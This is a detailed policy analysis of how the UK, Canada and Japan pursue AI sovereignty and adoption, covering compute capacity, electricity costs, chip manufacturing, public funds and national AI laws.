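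Funding has also been unsteady. In August 2024, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of the previous government's computing plans, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later, it promised Edinburgh up to £750 million.

### Growth Zones and the price of electricity

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government helps data-centre developers to get planning permission and power sooner. By January 2026 ministers had designated five, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, Lanarkshire and the North East of England. Each gets £5 million of public money for local AI adoption. DSIT credits the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but companies have only planned much of this, for sites they have yet to build. The trade association techUK still wrote of "ongoing uncertainty" around the zones after the government launched its investment fund.

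The price of electricity is the main reason for doubt. According to official figures, British industrial users paid about 26p per kilowatt-hour in 2023, roughly four times the American price. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a gap of 19p would cost it about £166 million a year. Very large customers negotiate better terms, so the true difference is probably smaller. The largest discount in the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, published in November 2025, is worth up to 2.4p per kilowatt-hour, in Scotland. It would save the same data centre about £21 million a year, leaving most of the gap.

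After OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in the spring of 2026, an MP asked what this meant for the North East zone. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in reply that energy pricing had not changed since the government announced the zone (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). This would rebut a claim that the government had changed the terms, but it doesn't address whether the price was too high for investors from the start.

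Grid connections may be a harder limit than price. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported in early 2026 that about 140 proposed data centres would together need some 50 gigawatts, more than Great Britain's peak demand. Many of these proposals are speculative, but they hold places in the queue and delay projects that have customers and finance. The government has set up a delivery unit to broker power for the zones and promotes the North Wales site partly because small nuclear reactors are planned nearby. Those reactors are unlikely to generate electricity before the mid-2030s, well after the 2030 compute target.

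### Chips and company stakes

Britain designs chips well but makes few of them, so the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, from June 2026, concentrates on design, photonics (moving data with light) and new materials. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million of the £1.1 billion is for a national AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. That £400 million includes an advance commitment to buy £150 million of novel chips from start-ups and British designers. A promised customer helps a chip start-up a great deal, because the start-up has to pay for design and factory time long before it sells anything. However, TSMC would almost certainly still manufacture the most advanced chips.

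The £750 million equals the sum that the 2025 spending review promised to Edinburgh. Without evidence that the two are separate budgets, adding them risks counting the same money twice.

The Sovereign AI Fund works more like a venture investor. It began as the unit Clifford had recommended, with up to £500 million. James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital became its chair. In its first year it provided computing time for a Cambridge materials model and £8 million for OpenBind, which is building a drug discovery dataset. Its first equity investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. techUK later counted three equity stakes and six agreements to supply companies with compute. The fund has also opened a £100 million competition to back British AI companies that could improve public services.

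These investments are sensible but modest. Wayve, a self-driving company in London, raised about $1 billion in one funding round in 2024, more than the whole fund. The fund can help keep some promising firms in Britain through their early years, but it is too small to finance a frontier developer.

### A new government breaks up the department

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where its work went. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the culture department took over telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service. A new AI Taskforce sits in the prime minister's office. According to Dods Political Intelligence's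 *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, Lord Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham.

Reactions were mixed. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes responsibility for technology as scattered across government. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, feared that the receiving departments would lack the capacity to give the subject proper attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). But a taskforce close to the prime minister can settle disputes that a small department would lose, such as one with the Treasury over electricity discounts. The drawback is that the people in charge of AI strategy, chip research and telecoms now answer to three different ministers.

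Onwurah's committee made the more basic complaint that the government had no realistic plan for sovereign capability. Onwurah told Computer Weekly that without one, Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners". The committee's statement to the Commons, published in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, records that the science secretary had named frontier models, chips and compute as the layers she wanted under British control. Those are the three most expensive parts of the stack. In October the government's scientific advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, also asked for a sovereignty plan. They warned that Britain could otherwise become merely a high-value customer for AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

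### The October 2026 Budget

John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, put more than £700 million into AI in the Budget of 28 October, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) itemises most of it:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million |
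| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre to find software weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10 million a year |

Healey also promised a chip-design programme in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. The Treasury presented the package as a way to cut dependence on other countries, but the four security programmes receive £415 million, about seven times the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund. Security may well be the better use of the money, because Britain already has expertise in biology and cyber defence, and a country can watch for new pathogens without owning a frontier model.

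The Biosecurity Lab, set up to protect the country from epidemics, will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it free use of their models, worth up to £200 million, and Google DeepMind will be a partner. The offer could be worth twice what the government is putting into the lab, though it presumably costs the companies less than that. The June directive cut off this kind of access, so the lab needs either an exemption negotiated in advance or open-weight models as a fallback.

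### Courting American companies while seeking independence from them

The whole programme combines British ambitions with reliance on American companies. The British Business Bank, a state-owned lender, is putting up to £150 million, its largest fund investment ever, into a fund for British hardware companies managed by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm. The Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. In the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, set the goal of the fastest AI adoption in the G7, but hospitals and banks trying to adopt AI quickly will usually buy American models.

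Ministers answer this in the Growth Zones paper, where they accept that allies will meet some of Britain's computing needs from abroad and aim to act independently only "where it matters most". Their position is reasonable, but it gives little guidance until they say which uses matter most, as the committee and the scientific advisers were both asking them to do.

The terms of the partnerships matter as much as their number. ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) finds that Britain's deals with large technology companies give it access to frontier models but do little to build domestic skill. It recommends requiring companies to transfer knowledge and develop systems jointly with British teams. That would help Britain more than credits, because trained people stay useful after a contract ends. American developers may not agree to it, however. Britain has some bargaining power as a large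 market with good researchers, but not enough to dictate terms.

### The proposal for a British open-weight model

George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, argued in October that Britain needs AI of its own because others could cut off foreign systems (Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). On 18 November the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a roadmap for this, proposing that Britain train a medium-sized open-weight model that would not compete with the best American systems.

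Britain has the hardware for this. SK Telecom used between about 75,000 and 112,000 chip-days to train its 519-billion-parameter model. With chips of similar speed, Isambard-AI could do the same work in two to three weeks if it did nothing else. A real project would need much more computing time, because developers run many trial versions before the final one. It would also need good data and experienced staff. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that the British company Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others in June for a model called Lumen Sovereign, which it plans to train on Isambard-AI. The government would have to explain what a state project would add to Cosine's.

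The most serious objection to Britain building its own model is that usable open-weight models already exist. A ministry that only wants a model nobody can switch off can download one today. South Korea and Japan can also argue that foreign models handle their languages less well, but this argument hardly applies to English. A defence agency might still reasonably want to know exactly what went into a model's training, and Britain would gain a team that knows how to build one. These benefits are real, but they last only if the government keeps paying for new versions.

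The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank whose largest donor is a foundation of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, would spend the money differently. Its paper *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI, and *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that a country without the best AI systems will be less able to defend itself or grow its economy. A government can buy American models for daily work and keep a British one in reserve, which weakens the second argument unless the reserve would take money and computing time from faster adoption.

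The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, published *Locked in* a week before the roadmap. In it, Powell, Prakash and Jung conclude that even ambitious reform is unlikely to give Britain a chokepoint of its own. They recommend that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models by pooling capability with other middle powers. A shared model would spread the cost of each new version, but the partners would first have to agree on who would train it, whose machines they would use, and who could use it in an emergency.

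## What is Canada doing to turn research into industry?

Canada spent most of the money from its 2017 AI plan on researchers. It now has more leading AI scientists than most countries of its size, but it has few large AI companies, and most Canadian businesses do not use AI. In June 2026, Mark Carney's government published a new strategy, AI for All, which gives more weight to adoption and Canadian-owned infrastructure.

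### What the 2017 strategy bought

CIFAR, the research organisation that received the C$125 million, used it to create research chairs, which pay for a professor's post and laboratory. The chairs belong to three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Each grew up around a scientist who was already there. Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto had kept working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, when most of the field had lost interest. Richard Sutton in Edmonton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The 2017 money gave these scientists' students and colleagues a reason to stay.

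*Canada’s new AI strategy includes $500M fund to back key firms* (Hemmadi and McIntyre, 2026) reports that the federal government added C$162.2 million for the chairs in 2021 and C$60 million to help the institutes commercialise their work. By June 2026 there were 143 chairs. The three sums total about C$347 million, half of what the new strategy adds to one computing subsidy.

Some of the research is in daily use. Ross Mitchell at Amii built Jenkins, a free program that writes up emergency doctors' notes, and hundreds of doctors in Alberta use it. The government says that some of them see up to 20 per cent more patients per shift. Because Jenkins is free and used in public hospitals, it does little to build an industry.

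### Why a large industry did not follow

The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the full text of AI for All, reports that Canada has more than 3,500 companies developing AI and that its AI start-ups raised C$3.1 billion of venture capital in 2025, the fifth-highest total in the world. However, the money went into a small number of deals, and nearly 70 per cent of start-ups led by Canadians end up with headquarters abroad. The United States has more customers and more capital, so moving there often makes sense for a growing firm. Google bought Hinton's start-up years before the present boom. Aidan Gomez, head of the Toronto model developer Cohere, said in a Globe and Mail report republished as CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), "We just constantly lose entrepreneurs and companies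 to our neighbour to the south."

Demand for AI within Canada is weak. Only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms, the government puts the share at about 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in France, 26 per cent in Germany and 29 to 42 per cent in the leading Nordic countries. Of the businesses that do not use AI, 78 per cent told Statistics Canada they could not see how it would help with what they sell. An AI company that starts in Canada therefore has to look for customers abroad early on.

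Canadian companies usually rent foreign-owned computers. Most cloud services and AI data centres in Canada have foreign owners, and the government says small firms have no affordable domestic option. As a result, public research money trains people whose employers pay American cloud companies.

### What AI for All promises

The government released the strategy on 4 June 2026, about five months late and eight days before the US directive that cut off Mythos and Fable. Its six pillars are protecting people from AI's harms, teaching them to use it, spreading it through the economy, building sovereign infrastructure, growing Canadian companies and forming alliances, including one with Germany that began in February.

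Canada's rule for infrastructure is "build-partner-buy". It will build key capabilities itself whenever it can, and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market. The policy's phrase "when appropriate" leaves ministers free to buy almost anything. The clearest example of building is a supercomputer for researchers and smaller companies. The government opened applications to develop it on 15 April 2026 and wants it finished by 2031, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

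The main economic target is for 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034. Businesses' plans implied that 14.5 per cent would be using it by mid-2026, up 2.5 percentage points in a year. To reach the target, adoption would then have to rise by about 5.7 points a year for eight years, more than twice as fast. This is possible, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly.

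How hard the target is to reach also depends on what counts as using AI. The Business Development Bank of Canada, a state-owned lender, found that 30 per cent of small and medium-sized firms already use generative AI tools, compared with the government's figure of 8 per cent. A plumber who drafts emails with a chatbot probably counts in the bank's survey, but not as someone using AI to produce a service. By the bank's looser definition, Canada is already halfway to its 60 per cent target and could reach it with little effect on productivity.

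The government also intends to be an "anchor customer", an early and reliable buyer whose orders help a young company win others. This directly addresses the shortage of customers, and companies can cite a federal contract when selling abroad. But the strategy includes no figure for how much Ottawa will buy, and a handful of pilot projects would not keep a company in Toronto.

### The compute gap

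The government cites an estimate that Canadian commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2030, measured by the electricity the data centres draw. It was finalising partnerships for sovereign data centres, whose developers have proposed 0.85 GW by 2030. These sites could later grow to 2.3 GW.

| | Capacity | Share of the 5.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres in Canada today | 300 MW | 5% |
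| Sovereign partnerships, proposed for 2030 | 850 MW | 15% |
| The same partnerships at full size | 2,300 MW | 42% |
| Pledge in the November 2026 budget | 500 MW | 9% |
| Bell's planned site in Saskatchewan | 1,200 MW | 22% |

The rows can't safely be added together, because the budget pledge or Bell's site could include some of the same capacity. The partnerships alone leave 4.65 GW for others to supply by 2030. The government expects American hyperscalers to provide much of it, and welcomes them. If they do, the shortage will end, but Canadian businesses will still depend on foreign companies, which will own most of the machines they use.

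Even with hyperscalers, 5.5 GW would be hard to reach. Capacity would have to double every year for four years from the 300 MW counted by the Boston Consulting Group and reported in Scott (2026), *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. Data centres drawing 5.5 GW continuously would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 8 per cent of the electricity Canada now generates. The government calls the grid clean but "currently constrained". Reevely (2026), in *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050*, reports a large new commitment to electrification, mostly in tax credits, but the target date for that commitment is twenty years after the compute target.

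The location of Canada's planned AI data centres also weakens the environmental case for them. More than 83 per cent of the country's electricity comes from low-emission sources, but DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) notes that over 90 per cent of future AI data-centre projects are in Alberta, whose grid has comparatively high emissions.

In December 2024 Justin Trudeau's government promised C$15 billion in loans and equity for data centres, hoping to generate C$45 billion of projects, but The Logic reports that the programme never launched.

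### How much of the money is new?

A government spokesperson put new and expanded funding at C$2.3 billion, CFJC Today reports. The public-affairs firm Counsel, in Counsel's *An Industrial Strategy for AI*, counts C$7.8 billion of commitments in the whole document and only about C$1 billion of new money. The two can be reconciled by listing the new and expanded programmes and where Counsel traces their funding:

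| Programme | C$ million | Source of funds, according to Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Regional AI Initiative, loans and grants for adoption | 500 | New |
| AI Missions Program, starting with health | 200 | New |
| Two health-data platforms | 200 | New |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 | New |
| Compute Access Fund | 700 | 2024 budget |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, investment in AI companies | 500 | Sovereign wealth fund, announced in spring 2026 |
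| Commercialisation at the three institutes | 130 | 2024 budget |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2024 budget |
| Total | 2,330 | |

The total matches the government's figure. The first four lines come to C$950 million, and the disagreement is over the other C$1.38 billion, which Counsel traces to earlier announcements. The most important disputed item is the C$700 million for compute, which Hemmadi and McIntyre describe as new but Counsel places inside the C$2 billion compute programme of 2024. If Counsel is right, Ottawa has moved money within that programme without enlarging it.

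Even the C$950 million may be too high. DLA Piper treats the two health-data platforms as part of the C$200 million health mission, which would reduce the new money to C$750 million. But the government's total adds up only if the platforms are separate from the mission, which slightly favours Counsel's reading.

### A strategy without an AI law

Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have put duties on companies behind "high-impact" systems, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament. Canadian technology companies had attacked it as potentially stricter than the EU's AI Act. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, says the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation, and the new strategy contains no plan to revive the bill. The strategy relies instead on promised privacy and online safety laws, a voluntary certificate for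 trustworthy AI, and more money for the safety institute.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks dropping an EU-style act was justifiable, but in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) he objects that companies have no duty to disclose where they use AI or which works they trained it on. The omission is odd, because disclosure burdens companies less than most regulation and the government itself names low trust as one of the main obstacles to adoption. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, the researcher Helen Hayes goes further and asks for independent safety audits and standards for AI companions, while Blair Attard-Frost of the University of Alberta calls the existing framework "mostly voluntary and opaque".

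Two events had exposed the gap. Sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok spread on the platform X, and adult victims in Canada had to rely largely on civil suits under rules that differ by province. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had already banned the killer's ChatGPT account for misuse related to violence. Talks with Ottawa led OpenAI to change its internal procedures but had not changed Canadian policy by June.

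Carney answered that legislation to protect children would follow within weeks. The government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, by 12 June. Lawyers had not expected either that bill or the privacy bill until the autumn.

### Can Canadian ownership deliver sovereignty?

The government writes that infrastructure must not depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Geist points out that keeping data in Canada does not protect it if an American court can order the data centre's operator to hand it over. The US CLOUD Act allows this for companies under American jurisdiction, wherever they store the data, potentially including Canadian companies with operations in the United States. Geist calls sovereign infrastructure "sovereignty theatre" unless a privacy law forbids such disclosure. Such a law would help, but a company facing conflicting laws might still choose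 to obey the American one.

Canada's dependence on foreign chips differs from its dependence on foreign cloud companies, because a GPU keeps working after it arrives, whereas a cloud company can end its service overnight. Canadian ownership therefore protects existing capacity fairly well. It hardly protects future capacity, because factories abroad make almost all GPUs, and the government's plan to strengthen Canadian chip design and spin off a state-owned photonics plant will not produce a substitute. Canadian ownership also would not have restored access to Fable in June, because Fable is a closed model. A Canadian data centre needs a Canadian or open-weight model to run on it, and the strategy promises support for both.

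Business critics doubt that the plan can build companies. Jim Balsillie, former co-head of the company that made the BlackBerry, called it "hype, spray and pray". Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada complained that it adds a dozen programmes to the more than 130 that founders already cannot navigate. Jim Hinton, an intellectual-property lawyer, sees no credible way for Canadians to own the legal rights to the technology. At the launch, Carney was asked whether an alliance of democracies could offer a credible alternative to the big American technology companies. He said that this was not necessarily a "winner-take-all" contest and that there was room to build critical mass in focused areas such as language models, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*. That is plausible for specialised business software, but the five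 priority sectors, from farming to robotics, cover much of the economy, and Canada will struggle to reach critical mass in all of them.

### What has happened since June

The budget of 5 November 2026 addressed two of the older weaknesses. To keep founders in the country, it created the Canada Growth Incentive, a tax break for entrepreneurs and investors modelled on an American one (McIntyre 2026, *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*). To improve access to compute, it promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of sovereign capacity through offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits to purchases in advance, and backstops, in which the state covers losses if a buyer fails.

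Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the compute programme, described to Scott the problem these tools address. A data-centre developer needs large, creditworthy customers before a bank will lend to it, so it prefers an established foreign company to a Canadian start-up. If Ottawa guarantees the purchases of a group of start-ups, a bank will accept the group as a customer. This could achieve more per dollar than a grant, because the government pays only when a buyer defaults. The government has yet to work out the details.

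As a technology customer, the government now has C$1 billion for a fund to speed up its own projects. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, notes that the government has not identified the projects, so the money could go to Canadian or American suppliers.

On 26 November Solomon announced C$52 million from the Compute Access Fund for 45 companies, Riehl (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. That brought the total to C$118 million for 89 companies, about 12 per cent of the C$1 billion fund. Applications far exceeded the original budget, so a lack of demand isn't holding the fund back. The last call for proposals closed in July 2025, so the companies named in November had apparently waited at least 16 months, a long time for a start-up whose computing needs change every few months.

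Solomon also raised the subsidy for computing bought from Canadian-owned providers from 67 to 80 per cent, but kept it at up to 50 per cent for foreign ones. A company that buys C$1 million of computing now pays C$200,000 if the provider is Canadian or C$500,000 if it is foreign. A Canadian provider can therefore charge up to two and a half times the foreign price and still be cheaper for the customer, up from about one and a half times before. This should quickly bring customers to Canadian data centres, but it also lets the centres raise their prices at public expense, and the new call for proposals is open only to projects in health and life sciences.

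## How does Japan plan to use AI to revive its industry?

The Japanese government wants factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI. It is also funding a chipmaker, Rapidus, and a model developer, Noetra, so that Japan can supply part of the technology itself. Japan has many potential customers for AI, including some of the world's largest makers of cars, robots and machine tools, but it has invested little in AI and its people have been slow to use it.

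### Fewer workers, fewer chips and little AI

Japan's working-age population has fallen from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million. In its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the Cabinet Office lists labour shortages, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages among the problems AI could ease. It also wants to reduce the "digital deficit", the gap between what Japan pays foreign companies for cloud services, software and online advertising and what it earns from selling them abroad. The gap was between ¥6 trillion and ¥7 trillion in 2024. Faster adoption of AI would probably widen the deficit at first, because most of the popular models are American.

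Japan has also lost its lead in semiconductors. Its companies had 50.3 per cent of world chip sales in 1988 and 10.0 per cent in 2019, according to *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). They mostly designed and made their own chips, while elsewhere designers such as Nvidia left manufacturing to foundries such as TSMC. Many people also blame a 1986 trade agreement with the United States for the decline.

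A communications ministry survey for fiscal 2024 found that 26.7 per cent of the Japanese public had used generative AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent of American and over 80 per cent of Chinese respondents (Azernews, *Tokyo targets major leap in AI use*, 2025). About 55 per cent of the Japanese firms surveyed used it in some of their work, compared with 90 per cent or more in the United States, Germany and China. Japan's Cabinet Office concedes in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that the gap with other growing countries had widened by 2025, in both use and private investment.

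### A law that mostly binds the government

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, usually called the AI Promotion Act. Most of its 28 articles concern the state, which must support research, open shared computing facilities and datasets to researchers and companies, train specialists, and write guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, it must also study cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies based on its findings. The prime minister chairs a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, which drafts a national AI plan.

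Companies have much less to do. Under Article 7, they should try to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, describes the second duty as only to "endeavor to cooperate", but in the official translation "endeavor" applies to using AI, not to cooperating. This difference has little practical effect because the Act contains no penalty for companies that refuse to cooperate.

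The government left penalties out of the Act mainly to encourage investment. FPF notes that Stanford's 2024 AI Index ranked Japan only twelfth in the world for private AI investment, and that Japanese officials expect detailed rules to go out of date quickly. The Cabinet Office presents the Act as an addition to existing laws, so privacy and copyright law still apply to AI.

Officials may still be able to put pressure on companies by publicising their misconduct. FPF cites Japanese press reports that officials could name offenders, but the Act does not mention this, so they would have to rely on a vague power in Article 16 to take "other necessary measures". Debates in parliament indicated that the Act also covers foreign companies, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Bad publicity would matter more to a Japanese bank that needs its customers' trust than to an American developer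 whose model is hard to replace.

A 2026 amendment to Japan's privacy law will let companies share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. It sets penalties for breaking these conditions. In July 2026 the government was still preparing the detailed regulations. The exemption will probably help AI developers more than anything in the AI Promotion Act, because it could give them access to records that companies would otherwise need each person's permission to share.

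### Two plans in seven months

The cabinet approved the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026, arguing that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, had changed the situation. It now expects to revise the plan every year. Both versions aim to spread the use of AI, develop it in Japan, make it trustworthy, and adapt jobs and education to it.

The second plan assigns each measure to named ministries. The most concrete result so far is GENAI, an AI service for 180,000 government employees. Officials intend to release it as open source so that local governments can use it. They also intend to subsidise AI for smaller firms and write rules for AI agents in public offices.

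The second plan has no numerical target for AI use. *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported that a draft of the first plan aimed to raise use among the public to 50 per cent and eventually 80 per cent. In July the cabinet promised only to set "appropriate benchmarks", which will make it hard to judge whether the plan has worked. The expected economic gain is modest. The plan cites official projections that faster adoption would add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, making output about 2 per cent higher after ten years.

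The July version, which came two weeks after the United States lifted its controls on Mythos and Fable, gives much more space to dependence on foreign suppliers. The government's aim is "AI Sovereignty", meaning the ability to choose among several models and keep services running if one of them disappears. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had proposed the move from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty" in May. Using several models is cheaper than building a Japanese substitute for everything, and it suits routine office work. It does less for cyber defence, because the plan relies on "highly capable frontier AI" to find weaknesses in critical government systems, and no Japanese company makes such a model.

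### Rapidus and the two-nanometre chip

Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 as a foundry that would compete with TSMC. Its factory is in Hokkaido, in northern Japan, and IBM is its technology partner. It plans to make "2-nanometre" chips, which are faster than the previous generation and use less power. The term is a label for the latest generation of manufacturing and no longer refers to any measured width.

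By June 2026 the Japanese government had put about ¥2.6 trillion (roughly US$16 billion) into Rapidus, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is about ten times the size of Britain's AI Hardware Plan. 吳 counts ¥2.354 trillion of the Japanese funding as research subsidies.

Rapidus has made working transistors of the new type, but turning them into memory cells is considerably harder, according to *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026). Static random-access memory (SRAM) is very fast memory inside the processor, and an advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, so even a low failure rate can ruin most of the chips on a wafer. People familiar with the project, cited in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), said that Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by summer 2026 to keep to its schedule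 and was at least several months behind.

On 3 December Rapidus postponed its most valuable product, chips for AI data centres. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, the rules and component data they need to design a chip for its factory. Rapidus had planned to offer one kit for cars and robots and another for AI data centres, and to start making both types of chip in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) reports that the simpler chips are still due then, but that the AI chips will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus attributes the delay to customers' rising demands, which may be true but does not explain the trouble with SRAM, the memory built into the chips. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips for Apple in the summer of 2026, so Rapidus's AI chips will arrive more than a year and a half later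 at best.

Rapidus may find it as hard to win customers as to fix its manufacturing process. In July it had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to a large order, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). In October it signed up 17 partners, including the American software company Synopsys, but they will help customers design chips rather than buy chips themselves. An analyst quoted in 半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026) expects Rapidus to find business among firms too small to get priority at TSMC. An executive at one potential customer said the company could not move everything to Rapidus, because TSMC might not take it back if Rapidus failed. Rapidus will therefore probably start with small orders, which is a problem because its factory's costs are much the same whether it is full or half empty.

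Rapidus hopes to sell shares to the public around March 2032. One government official said it would take ten years to know whether the project had worked, and that nobody could take responsibility for the result. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have a source of advanced chips outside Taiwan and new business for its makers of chip materials and equipment.

### Noetra and publicly funded compute

The economy ministry, METI, began subsidising private AI data centres well before Noetra existed. In April 2024 it offered ¥72.5 billion to five companies, most of it to the cloud provider Sakura Internet. METI also pays part of the computing costs of Japanese model developers, including start-ups such as Sakana AI, through a programme called GENIAC.

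Japan has committed much more money to Noetra. Stan (2026), in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, reports ¥387.3 billion of public money this fiscal year and up to ¥1 trillion over five years. The money comes from bonds the government issues to pay for cutting carbon emissions. The government justifies this by promising energy-efficient AI for machines, though the link to emissions is weak.

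Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda lead Noetra's 44 investors, and they and other members lend engineers to the company. Noetra will train its first models on computers that Japanese companies already operate, then move to its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs. The market research firm IDC (2026) estimates that the new cluster will have at least 30 times the theoretical performance of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading AI computer.

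The cluster is still small beside the largest American ones. NVIDIA (2026) gives its capacity as 140 megawatts, while the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1,200:

140 MW / 1,200 MW ≈ 0.12

Noetra will therefore have about an eighth of the electrical capacity of a single American site in Texas. The gap in computing power should be somewhat smaller, because Rubin chips do more computation per watt than the older chips in Texas. But Noetra's cluster will not open until June 2028, and American companies plan to have larger sites by then.

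But even if its chips were no faster than SK Telecom's, it could supply the computing for that company's 519-billion-parameter model in three to four days.

| Fiscal year (from April) | Rapidus | Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Design kit for cars and robots | Work starts on a reasoning model with strong Japanese |
| 2027 | First 2-nanometre chips, from October at the earliest | Construction of the cluster begins |
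| 2028 | AI data-centre chips, at the earliest | Cluster opens; model for text, images, video and audio |
| 2030 | – | Model that understands physical space |
| 2031 | Planned share sale | – |

The dates for the models come from Noetra itself. Nvidia's announcement promises that Japanese developers and companies will get the trained weights.

### Is factory data an advantage?

Noetra eventually aims to build physical AI, meaning models that interpret the real world and control machines such as robots, vehicles and production lines. The case for Japan specialising in this rests on factory data. American companies trained language models largely on internet text, but there is no comparable public source of data on how hard a robot should grip a part or how an experienced worker corrects a fault. Factories hold some of this information and could record much more.

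Noetra's investors include the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which can supply data and then put the finished models into products they already sell. Their customers have a reason to buy because workers are in short supply. Japan wants more than 30 per cent of the global AI robotics market by 2040, a share worth an estimated $133 billion.

But China has far more new robots to learn from. Factories there installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 per cent of the world total, while Japan installed about 44,500, or 8 per cent, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese manufacturers supplied over half of the robots installed in China.

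The number of robots is an imperfect guide to useful data, because most industrial robots repeat a fixed program and record little. Whether companies record the right things and share them probably matters more. Several of Noetra's investors compete directly, including the machine-tool makers DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak, and their settings for a difficult cut are trade secrets. In the second Basic Plan, the government promises shared data platforms and protection against leaks, but it does not settle what a company would get in return for its data. If members contribute only what they would happily show a rival, Noetra will have only ordinary data to use on its powerful cluster.

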